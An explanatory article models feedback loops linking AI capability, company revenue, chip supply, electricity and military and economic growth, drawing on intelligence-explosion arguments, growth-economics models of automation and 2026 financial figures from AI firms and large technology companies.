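# Feedback loops between AI, economic growth, military strength, power grids and cyber operations

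## How the loops work and what they connect

Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on the rest of the economy and also changes it. Developers need money, computer chips, electricity and skilled people to build AI systems. Those systems can then earn money, help engineers design chips or plan power lines, or serve an army. When one of these effects expands AI development, it forms a feedback loop.

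One such chain runs through revenue. A company releases a better model, customers pay more for it, and the company spends the money on data centres, which house the specialised chips that train and run its models. The new data centres need more electricity. If power companies can supply it, the company can use the added computing power to train a still better model. 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, reports that frontier AI companies have increased their computing power by about 3–4 times a year while their revenues have grown by about 4–5 times a year. With twice the chips, a company can run twice as many copies of a model and also train a better one, so revenue may more than double. The figures are consistent with this loop but don't prove it, because AI companies have also raised hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, and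 the growth rates don't show how much of the computing power was bought with customers' money.

Other chains leave AI by different routes. The links that could carry a change out into the world, and perhaps back, are these:

- AI to economic output, when firms produce more with the same people or researchers invent things faster.
- Output to chips and power, when a richer economy pays for more chip factories, data centres and power plants.
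- AI to grid engineering, when software helps engineers to plan, approve and run a larger electricity network.
- Output to arms, when a larger economy supports larger armed forces.
- AI to weapons design, when AI shortens the research and testing behind a new weapon.
- Military demand back to AI, when armed forces buy chips, models and research.
- Cyber operations, meaning attacks on computer systems and the defence of them, to any of the others. An attacker can black out a data centre or steal a model; a good defender keeps both safe.

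Each link carries an effect in only one direction. If AI helps to design a better missile, the missile changes the military balance, but it affects AI development only if the missile programme sends money, chips or trained people back to AI developers.

### Reinforcing and balancing loops

A reinforcing loop is a chain of causes that returns to its start and enlarges the original change. In a savings account, for example, a larger balance earns more interest, which enlarges the balance further. A balancing loop shrinks the original change instead. New data centres push up the price of electricity, which makes the next data centre less profitable, so companies build fewer of them. A loop is balancing if it has an odd number of links in which more of one thing means less of the next, and reinforcing if that number is even or zero.

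A reinforcing loop can amplify decline as well as growth. In the revenue chain, if customers leave, the company buys fewer chips, its next model disappoints, and more customers leave.

Loop gain is how much of a change comes back after one trip round a loop. Suppose an AI company earns an unexpected $100 million and spends it on chips, which bring in another $50 million to spend over their working life. The gain is then 0.5. The next trip brings in $25 million, then $12.5 million, and the total settles at $200 million. With a gain of 0.9, the total would reach $1 billion. With a gain of one or more, the sums don't shrink, and the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

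A delay is the time between a change in one link and its effect on the next, such as the years between ordering a power plant and switching it on. Doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate. When growth is slow, doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so a quantity doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year and in about six years at 12%.

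### A model with two quantities

Let x stand for AI capability and y for the resources that go into it, say chips and power, with both scaled to start at 1. The smallest useful model of a loop between them is

x′ = gx + ay

y′ = gy + bx

where x′ and y′ are the yearly rates at which x and y increase. The number g is the rate at which each would grow if left alone, a is how strongly resources add to AI, and b is how strongly AI adds to resources.

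After a while x and y settle into growing at a common rate, λ. Then x′ = λx and y′ = λy, so the two equations become (λ − g)x = ay and (λ − g)y = bx. Multiply one by the other, cancel xy, and what remains is (λ − g)² = ab. The long-run growth rate is therefore

λ = g + √(ab)

These values are illustrative, not estimates of any real economy. If g is 2% a year and a and b are both 0.1, the square root is 0.1 and long-run growth is 12%. If the return link is a hundred times weaker, with b = 0.001, growth is 3%. If b is zero, growth is 2% however large a is. There is then no loop, because resources still help AI but AI doesn't add to resources.

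In this last case, with a = 0.1 and b = 0, x starts out growing at 12% a year, exactly as it does when the loop is complete. Its growth then slows to 7% after ten years and 3% after ninety. A few years of fast growth in AI are therefore poor evidence of a loop. Better evidence would come from the return link, by measuring whether AI adds to the supply of chips, power or money. 80,000 Hours makes a related point about electric light, which was a great improvement but didn't create a self-sustaining loop, because people stop buying more lamps once they have enough.

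In the model, any positive b raises long-run growth because nothing wears out and an addition to y feeds x forever. In practice, chips wear out and weapons go out of date, so a loop produces growth only if it adds more than decay removes. If x and y would each shrink by 5% a year without the loop (g = −5%), the strong loop still yields growth of 5% a year, while the weak one leaves both shrinking by 4% a year.

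The model also keeps a and b constant, whereas a shortage of electricity would weaken a real link as the quantities grew, and better technology might strengthen one. With fixed links, growth settles at a steady percentage rate. Super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, requires links that strengthen over time.

### What delay does

Now let the effects take time, with a total delay of T years round the loop. What arrives today left when x and y were smaller, by a factor that depends on how fast they have been growing since. The condition becomes

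(λ − g)² = ab·e^(−λT)

Only the total delay matters, so two years on one link and three on the other have the same effect as five on one. With g = 2% and a = b = 0.1, a delay of five years lowers growth from 12% to about 9.8%, and ten years lowers it to about 8.5%. The doubling time rises from just under six years to about seven with the five-year delay and about eight with the ten-year delay.

So a delay slows a modest loop modestly and a strong loop far more. If both links are ten times stronger, with a = b = 1, the undelayed growth rate is 102% a year, and a five-year delay reduces it to about 39%. Without the delay, the quantities would multiply many times over in five years, so effects that arrive five years late reflect much smaller quantities. If AI depends on new power plants, this weakens the case for expecting it to double every few months, unless the plants come faster or developers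 can go a long way without them.

### Amdahl's law

AI might shorten the delays themselves. How far it can do so depends on how much of each delay consists of work that AI can speed up, and a rule from computer engineering sets the limit. Amdahl's law holds that speeding up one stage of a process saves at most the share of time that the stage takes. If s is the share of the time that stays as it was, p the share that gets faster (so that s + p = 1), and N the number of times faster it gets, then

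speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

However large N becomes, the speedup never exceeds 1/s.

Suppose dinner takes 15 minutes of chopping and then 45 minutes in the oven. A machine that chops five times faster cuts the total from 60 minutes to 48, a speedup of 1.25. Even a machine that chops instantly only cuts it to 45 minutes. The share of time spent on a step limits how much speeding up that step can help. Hill and Marty (2017) point out in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* that a program that spends 75% of its time on one function runs at most four times faster, even if that function becomes infinitely fast.

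The argument comes from Amdahl (1967), then an engineer at IBM, who was sceptical of computers built from many processors working in parallel. Managing data accounted for 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and he thought it unlikely that this work could be split among processors. He estimated that, even after generous improvements, this overhead alone would limit the speedup to five to seven times.

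Twenty years later, Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on a machine with 1,024 processors. The processors could not share 0.4–0.8% of the work, which under the formula limits the speedup to roughly 110 to 200 times. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, explained the gap by noting that the formula assumes the job stays the same size. People with a faster computer usually take on a bigger job in the same time, and the part that grows is mostly the part that many processors can share.

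Gustafson's objection partly applies to AI. An engineer with better software may test a thousand layouts for a power line where she once tested ten, and end up with a better line. Amdahl's formula leaves out this gain, but the software does not get the transformer delivered any sooner. If engineering analysis takes one year of a five-year delay around the weaker two-way loop above, using AI to make it instantaneous would cut the delay to four years and raise long-run growth from 9.8% to 10.2%. To raise growth further, AI would have to shorten manufacturing, construction or the wait for permission.

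### From Good's argument to three intelligence explosions

The best-known AI loop involves only AI itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) developed the idea and defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* quotes a passage in which Good says that the first ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the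 twentieth century.

The forecast failed, though the argument may still hold. It shows that a loop could exist and would be reinforcing, but not how large the gain is (how much better each new machine is) or how long the delay is (the time each takes to build). Those two numbers determine whether the result is an explosion or ordinary technical progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Most technologies arguably take part in feedback loops, and AI has done so for a long time. Self-sustaining acceleration requires more, because AI systems must be enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

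*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, splits Good's single loop into three according to what AI would be improving. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods and other programming improvements. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design now done by companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots do the work of making chips, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories. The software loop would probably come first because its work is entirely virtual and its delays are the shortest. Adding each loop to the ones before it gives three possible intelligence explosions.

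| Type of explosion | Work that AI has taken over | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model: about three months | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Bringing new technology into factories and making the chips: many months | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ times |
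| Full-stack | All of that, plus the physical work of making chips | Building new chip factories: years | About 90% | About 10²³ times, using energy captured on Earth |

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the software that runs on it. "Accelerates" means each doubling takes less time than the one before, which happens if doubling a loop's inputs more than doubles its output.

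Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The software figure, for example, depends on an estimate that doubling research effort yields 1.2 doublings of software quality, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At any value below one, progress slows after an initial spurt. The evidence for chips is firmer, since each past doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, but that record includes spending on laboratories and equipment as well as researchers' thinking.

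The chance of acceleration rises down the table, and so does the delay. Slower loops may therefore be more dependable, which is close to the centre of the disagreement about how fast AI could change the world. 80,000 Hours find two main camps among the people who have thought most about the question. One camp, which includes many mathematicians and computer scientists, gives most weight to software and expects an intelligence explosion lasting 3–12 months. The other, which includes many economists, gives more weight to chips and robots and expects a gradual acceleration over 5–20 years.

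The type of loop also affects which countries gain. According to Forethought, a software explosion would most probably happen in the United States, which has most AI computing power, and would concentrate power in very few hands, perhaps one company. An AI-technology explosion would also need the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can expand heavy industry quickly, including China and the Gulf states.

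All of these odds apply only if AI has already taken over the work in the table's second column, and they exclude human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. Those exclusions matter a great deal for power grids, armies and cyber operations. A utility that takes years to connect a data centre delays every loop that needs new computing power. A war or a successful cyber attack could cut a link, while a frightened government might pay to strengthen one.

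## From AI research to faster economic growth

When AI systems take over AI research, progress may speed up or fade away. The outcome depends on how much research a better AI can do and on how much harder the next improvement is to find. Growth economists put both into one equation. Let A stand for the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and R for the research effort that goes into improving it. Then

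growth rate of A = c · A^(−β) · R^λ

where c is a constant. The number β is a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, the same team achieves only half its former growth rate once A has doubled. The number λ is a measure of how well researchers add up. With λ = 1, twice the effort brings twice the growth. With λ = 0.7 it brings about 1.6 times, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

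While people do the research, R grows slowly, and growth in A settles at λ/β times the growth in R. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses λ = 1 and β = 3 for the economy as a whole, based on work by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). Research effort must then double three times for technology to double once. Chips have been much easier to improve. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2 for transistors per chip, so λ/β is about five, the same as Forethought's figure for chips. Even so, the chip industry had to raise its research effort 18-fold over about half a century to keep transistor counts growing at a steady rate. Forethought estimates the ratio at 1.2 for AI software.

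### Research that speeds itself up

Now let AI do the research. If software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, R rises in step with A. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller. With β = 1 and λ = 0.7, the multiplier is 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81, so each doubling cuts the growth rate by about 19%. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.7, it is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%.

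Suppose A starts out growing at 10% a year. With β = 1, its growth slows to 4% a year after fifty years. With β = 0.5, growth reaches 20% after 25 years and 40% after about 37. Progress can therefore accelerate for decades before becoming fast. After fifty years, the equation gives an infinite A, so something it leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, must have slowed growth by then.

The starting speed matters as much as the exponents. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues) cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year since 2012, which means efficiency has tripled every year. If AI systems took over the research at that pace, the fifty years would shrink to less than five with the same exponents (β = 0.5 and λ = 0.7). This difference in starting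 speed largely explains why the two camps that 80,000 Hours describes expect such different speeds.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that R rises in proportion to A. AI research relies partly on experiments, which need chips however capable the researcher is, and people may continue to do some of the work. If AI does a share f of the research tasks, and R rises only as A^f, growth speeds up only if fλ is greater than β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, AI would have to do more than 71% of the research.

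### Several loops at once

The required share is much lower when other loops also operate. Davidson and colleagues built a model of the whole economy in which AI improves several technologies at once and research in one sector helps the others. Some of its loops are technological, like Forethought's software and chip-technology loops, and others are economic. In the economic loops, AI raises output directly, by doing part of the work of making goods and services, and indirectly, by helping research outside computing. People can then invest the extra output in more chips.

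Without AI, the only loop in their model runs between output and ordinary capital (machines and buildings). More output pays for more capital, which produces more output. But a tenth lathe adds less than the first if there is nobody to operate it, so returns diminish and growth stays steady. AI changes this because a company can buy it like a machine and have it do a worker's job.

Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes super-exponential if the loop gain is greater than one, meaning that each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. To work out whether it is, they need only labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each technology, and the share of each sector's tasks that AI has taken over.

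A simplified calculation, which is not the formula in their paper, shows how these combine. Suppose that AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, and that the AI workforce grows by 1%. Using the ratios of research to results given above, four things follow in the long run:

- Producers have f% more labour at their disposal. Output rises by f% once they have added machines to match.
- General research effort also rises by f%. At one doubling of technology for every three of research, this improves technology by f/3%. Labour receives about two-thirds of income, so the eventual gain in output, again with machines to match, is f/3 divided by 2/3, or 0.5f%.
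- Chip research yields 5f% more computing power per dollar.
- Software research makes each chip do 1.2f% more.

The size of the AI workforce depends on spending, the computing power each dollar buys and software efficiency, so it grows by a further f × (1 + 0.5 + 5 + 1.2), or 7.7f per cent. The loop gain is 7.7f, which is greater than one when f is more than 13 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues also arrive at 13%, but the match doesn't confirm the inputs. Their model gives a task in hardware research about ten times the weight of one in ordinary production, while the simplified version gives it five times. Davidson also works at Forethought, which supplied the chip and software estimates used here. In the paper's model, growth rises steeply even before the threshold, and the economy's steady growth rate doubles when AI does only 8% of tasks. Anton Korinek, one of the four authors, did this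 research at the University of Virginia and now works at the Anthropic Institute.

The simplified version also shows why software gets so much attention. If AI did all the research on AI software and nothing else, the gain would be 1.2, which is enough. At 0.4, the bottom of Forethought's range, software research alone would not be enough, and AI would also have to do about 12% of the research on chips.

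None of this establishes when growth would take off. Davidson and colleagues warn that it may take many decades if the economy is only just past the threshold. In their illustrative calculation, AI does all software research and a small fraction of the work elsewhere, and output approaches infinity within six years. Both results leave out tasks that only people can do and that slow everything else down.

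### Why scarce tasks hold output back

The 13% threshold relies on a Cobb–Douglas formula, a standard economic simplification that multiplies together the amounts of work done on different tasks. If the work done on some tasks becomes unlimited, so does output, even if nothing else improves. Under this formula, a hospital with unlimited paperwork could treat unlimited patients with the same number of nurses. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and regard bottlenecks as an important part of the economics of AI. Bottlenecks are inputs or tasks that stay scarce and limit total output when everything else becomes abundant.

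The elasticity of substitution measures how easily a cheap task can replace a scarce one. When it equals 1, the Cobb–Douglas value, each task keeps the same share of total costs however cheap it becomes. When it is below 1, a task's share shrinks as the task becomes cheaper, and more of the money goes to the tasks that remain scarce.

Jones and Tonetti make the strongest case that such tasks, which they call weak links, will slow growth. Their reasoning is easiest to follow with an elasticity of 0.5. Output Y then obeys

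1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …

where Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts done of each task and the a's are fixed weights. The terms on the right are proportional to what the economy spends on each task. Suppose that tasks making up half of all costs become free and unlimited. Their terms fall to zero, the right-hand side halves, and output doubles. If tasks making up 95% of costs become free, one-twentieth of the right-hand side remains and output rises 20 times. This is Amdahl's law with costs in place of time.

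For a free share s and any elasticity σ below 1, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The calculation holds the other tasks fixed, so it assumes that the people whose work has become free do nothing. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) instead, which is a large difference.

| Share of costs that becomes free | Output multiplied by, at elasticity 0.3 | At elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 0.5, if everyone freed moves to the remaining tasks |
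|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| One-third (roughly work done at a computer) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 400 |

Unlimited free software would make the economy only about 2% larger at an elasticity of 0.5, which is a useful check on claims that rest on progress in programming alone. The right-hand column is an upper limit, since an accountant can't quickly become a good electrician. But over a decade or two, many people could retrain and younger people could choose different jobs from the start, so the static calculation understates what AI could do over that period. Jones and Tonetti's longer simulations do let workers change jobs.

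Some evidence supports the choice of elasticity. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti cite studies that put the elasticity between capital and labour at around 0.5. They argue that the elasticity between tasks should be no higher, because the measured figure includes firms' freedom to hand more tasks to machines. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% at its peak around 2000 to 3.0%. An elasticity below 1 would produce this pattern, in which computing becomes so cheap that its share of income falls even as people use far more of it.

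That evidence concerns machines that did a fairly fixed set of jobs. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI may keep taking over new tasks, and that if it does so fast enough, growth can still become super-exponential despite the bottlenecks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how quickly AI will take over the tasks people still do.

### What past automation implies

To estimate how much work machines have taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that each industry needs and to judge, decade by decade, which of them had been automated. By this estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

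The gain from automation came mostly from machines improving after they had replaced workers. When a firm first replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost about the same, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. But the machine then improves much faster than a person does, by 3.6 percentage points a year on average. If automation had stopped in 1950, with machines still improving at the tasks they already did, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and capital don't account for. The tasks that hadn't been automated would have limited how much those better machines could raise output.

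If the share of income going to capital stays stable and people improve slowly at their own tasks, output per person grows at roughly x/(1 − σ), where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With x = 1.7% and σ = 0.3, growth is about 2.4% a year. For explosive growth, meaning world output growing by more than 30% a year, x would have to be around 21%. Machines would then take over half of the remaining human tasks every three or four years, compared with about forty years at the historical pace.

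Jones and Tonetti then projected the economy under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern of American business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. The faster projection starts with growth at 4.2%, about twice the trend, so it isn't a forecast from present conditions.

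Both projections contain what Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel, in which automation helps people find new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. They describe its strength with a number, Φ. If Φ is above one, growth is super-exponential. If it is below one, growth settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. The computer-industry version has Φ = 2.06, so bottlenecks delay the take-off by decades but don't prevent it. The version based on past business has Φ = 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, growth would very slowly rise to 19% a year. At Φ = 0.90, it would settle at 9%. A small error in measuring Φ would therefore greatly change the long-run forecast, and for a long time nobody would notice. In the projection based on past business, a world where machines eventually do everything and one where people always keep 3% of tasks look the same for the next 75 years.

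These results are less precise than they look. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people in business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The projections have also changed. In January, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found output 19% higher by 2060, and in March they used 0.3. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later talk by Jones, gives 0.2. The conclusion that bottlenecks slow growth has not changed, but the size of the delay remains uncertain.

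The post also directly disputes the slow projections. It predicts that robots will do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that the economy will grow at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity between human tasks and everything else stops mattering once human labour is no longer the scarce input, and energy or materials would limit growth instead. The post also notes that most of the economic data end between 2017 and 2023, too early for recent AI to have had much effect.

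This is a fair objection to projecting the past forward, but the evidence for the alternative is thin. The alternative relies mainly on METR's tests of how long a task AI systems can complete, and on the claim that progress at a computer will carry over to physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people will probably keep for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a confused patient with dementia through the night. The slow projections are badly wrong if robots can do such work by 2030. Otherwise, the economy would still face bottlenecks even if AI could master nearly all office work. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take these constraints.

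### The evidence so far and the next ten years

A sector can automate tasks quickly for thirty years without pulling ahead in measured productivity. According to Jones and Tonetti, between 1987 and 2017 machines took over 3.2% of the remaining human tasks in the software industry each year, twice the pace in retail. Yet total factor productivity grew by 1.8% a year in software and 1.7% in retail. These figures end before AI systems could write much code, and the official software category includes other kinds of publishing, so they don't establish how AI will affect productivity.

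Davidson and colleagues report much faster growth in inputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Productivity figures can help to answer the separate question of whether the economy gets back more than it spends on that computing power.

The best-known low estimate for the next decade comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. As Jones and Tonetti report, he calculated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024) questioned some of his choices of data and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, the economy would be less than 1% more productive than it would otherwise have been by Acemoglu's estimate, and about 7% more productive by Aghion and Bunel's. Total factor productivity in American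 business has grown by an average of 1.2% a year since 1950, so an extra 0.7 points would be a clear improvement, though nowhere near explosive growth.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that even rapid progress in AI might show up late in such figures, because growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. He adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers forward, because an attacker with AI needs to break only one of them, such as the financial system, to do great damage.

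AI could do a lot of good even if output grows slowly. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses Jones's work, notes that AI may help researchers make faster progress against diseases such as cancer. People would value longer and healthier lives far more than the effect on output suggests. But a cure would feed back into AI only if it brought in money for new data centres. If Acemoglu is right, the wider economy will add very little to what AI companies can spend over the next ten years, so they will have to get the money from their own customers and investors.

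## Revenue, chips and electricity as limits on AI growth

AI companies' customers pay for only a small share of the data centres the industry is building. Most of the rest is paid for by investors, lenders and large technology companies using money from their older businesses, so growth depends on how long these funders will wait for a return, as well as on sales. It also depends on whether factories and power companies can supply enough chips and electricity.

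### What the industry earns and spends

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second. The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) takes these figures from the company's prospectus for its public share sale. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, its latest sales scaled up to a full year, rose from about $71 billion to $81 billion during October.

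OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes no such accounts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an unnamed person for its third-quarter figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the annualised rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier. In late September, unnamed sources gave Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a figure close to $70 billion, but OpenAI told investors that month that the rate was about $50 billion.

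US rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus. This requirement covers Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion but not its 2026 quarterly figures. Anthropic is still legally liable for the quarterly figures, so they are more reliable than OpenAI's. Anthropic's revenue also looks higher relative to OpenAI's because the two companies count sales differently. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

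The biggest spenders on data centres are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta. The table combines figures from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The quarterly amounts are the companies' unaudited results, and the last column contains their forecasts. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending.

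| Company | Capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | Free cash flow, same quarter | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | −$33.5bn | about $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $18.6bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | $210bn | −$26bn | $720–740bn |

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $27 billion in revenue in the quarter, or 13% of what these four companies spent. At the latest annualised rates, their combined revenue would be $131 billion, about 18% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's revenue covered its own costs. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and Anthropic lost $567 million.

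The percentages are only a rough guide, because the revenue and the spending belong to different companies. Anthropic mostly rents its computing power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's own capital spending in the first half of 2026 was just $482 million. The companies it rents from buy the chips upfront and recover the cost from rent over several years. They also build for other purposes, and about a third of Amazon's spending was outside its cloud division. The 13% excludes the four companies' own AI revenue, but adding all their cloud sales would count some money twice, because Anthropic can use a customer's payment to pay rent to Amazon. The spending total is also incomplete, since it excludes companies such as SpaceX, which planned to invest $88 billion in 2026.

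It is fairer to compare a year's revenue with a year's depreciation. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which last about six years. The rest goes to data centres, which last between seven and 40 years. If all four companies divide their spending this way, the buildings last 20 years, and spending continues at the third-quarter rate of $840 billion a year, each year's spending adds about $106 billion to annual depreciation. That is equal to most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, and it excludes electricity, staff and interest. A second year of spending at the same rate would add another $106 billion to annual depreciation.

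### One dollar round the investment loop

In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing, so it had $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of computing. The loop gain depends on how much revenue the next dollar of computing brings in. That may be much less than the average, so the $2.08 figure doesn't establish that the gain is above one.

Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports that Anthropic had an additional $5 billion in computing costs in the third quarter and that its revenue per dollar of computing fell. If the $5 billion is the increase over the second quarter, the reading that fits this fall, it came with $5.4 billion of extra revenue, or $1.08 for each extra dollar of computing. If a company spent all its extra revenue on computing, the feedback loop's gain would be just above one, but after salaries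 and other costs it would probably be below one. A single quarter is weak evidence because a company pays to train a model before it can sell it, but Anthropic's recent growth may have needed money from investors as well as customers.

Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock-market debut. Business partners agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares. They include Nvidia, Broadcom and Google, which supply AI companies with chips or computing power. Some of their investment will therefore come back to them as orders, and these orders are weaker evidence of demand than payments from ordinary customers.

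The large technology companies are also seeking financing beyond their own profits. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, and *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a $40 billion deal under which SpaceX will lease chips and servers.

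In the last link of the loop, better or cheaper AI increases revenue. When a company halves its price, customers must more than double their use for revenue to rise. OpenAI cut prices in 2026 and still increased its quarterly revenue by nearly 50%. This suggests that demand responds strongly to price, although new models and software agents arrived at the same time and may explain some of the growth. OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months.

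AI can also reduce the revenue that funds it, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Google earns less from advertising when people use the AI version of its search engine, as one of its executives acknowledged in October. Alphabet's shares then lost nearly $500 billion in value in a day.

Many of the costs will remain if revenue falls short of expectations. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, about half of it before the end of 2030. Tully examined $630 billion of its computing contracts and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of them by value. These contracts give suppliers the confidence to build, which strengthens the feedback loop while sales grow. In a downturn, Anthropic would have to pay for computers it did not need and would have less money for research.

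### Chips and memory

Even with more revenue, AI companies can't quickly get more advanced chips than existing factories can make. Most of the world's capacity to make these chips is in Taiwan, chiefly at TSMC. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that efforts to build enough capacity elsewhere are still early and may not reduce dependence on Taiwan much in the foreseeable future. It also warns that it competes for computing power with richer companies, many of which design their own chips.

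A new chip factory takes years to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. At the historical pace of construction, a factory started in response to strong AI sales in late 2026 would produce few chips before 2030. Existing factories can produce more if their owners add machines, but the manufacturers of those machines also have long order backlogs.

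AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked in layers beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large amounts. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved its entire memory output for 2026. A factory can switch from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, but Micron has estimated that storing the same amount of data that way takes about three times as much silicon. Switching production to supply AI therefore leaves less memory for phones and ordinary computers.

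Better chip designs can get more computing power out of the same factory, and more efficient software can get more use out of the same chip. Meta, for example, expects to cut the cost of running its AI assistant, Muse, to less than a tenth of its current level within a year. Companies can make these gains faster than they can build new factories.

### How much electricity data centres use

The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, or just under 3%. At that rate, their consumption would grow 15% a year and double every five years. The longer forecasts are uncertain, with a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035.

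These amounts are manageable worldwide, but data centres cluster in a few places and individual sites have become very large. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put Colossus 2, part of SpaceX's complex in Tennessee, first among operating AI data centres at about 946 megawatts. At full power for a year, it would use 8.3 TWh, or 2% of what all the world's data centres used in 2024.

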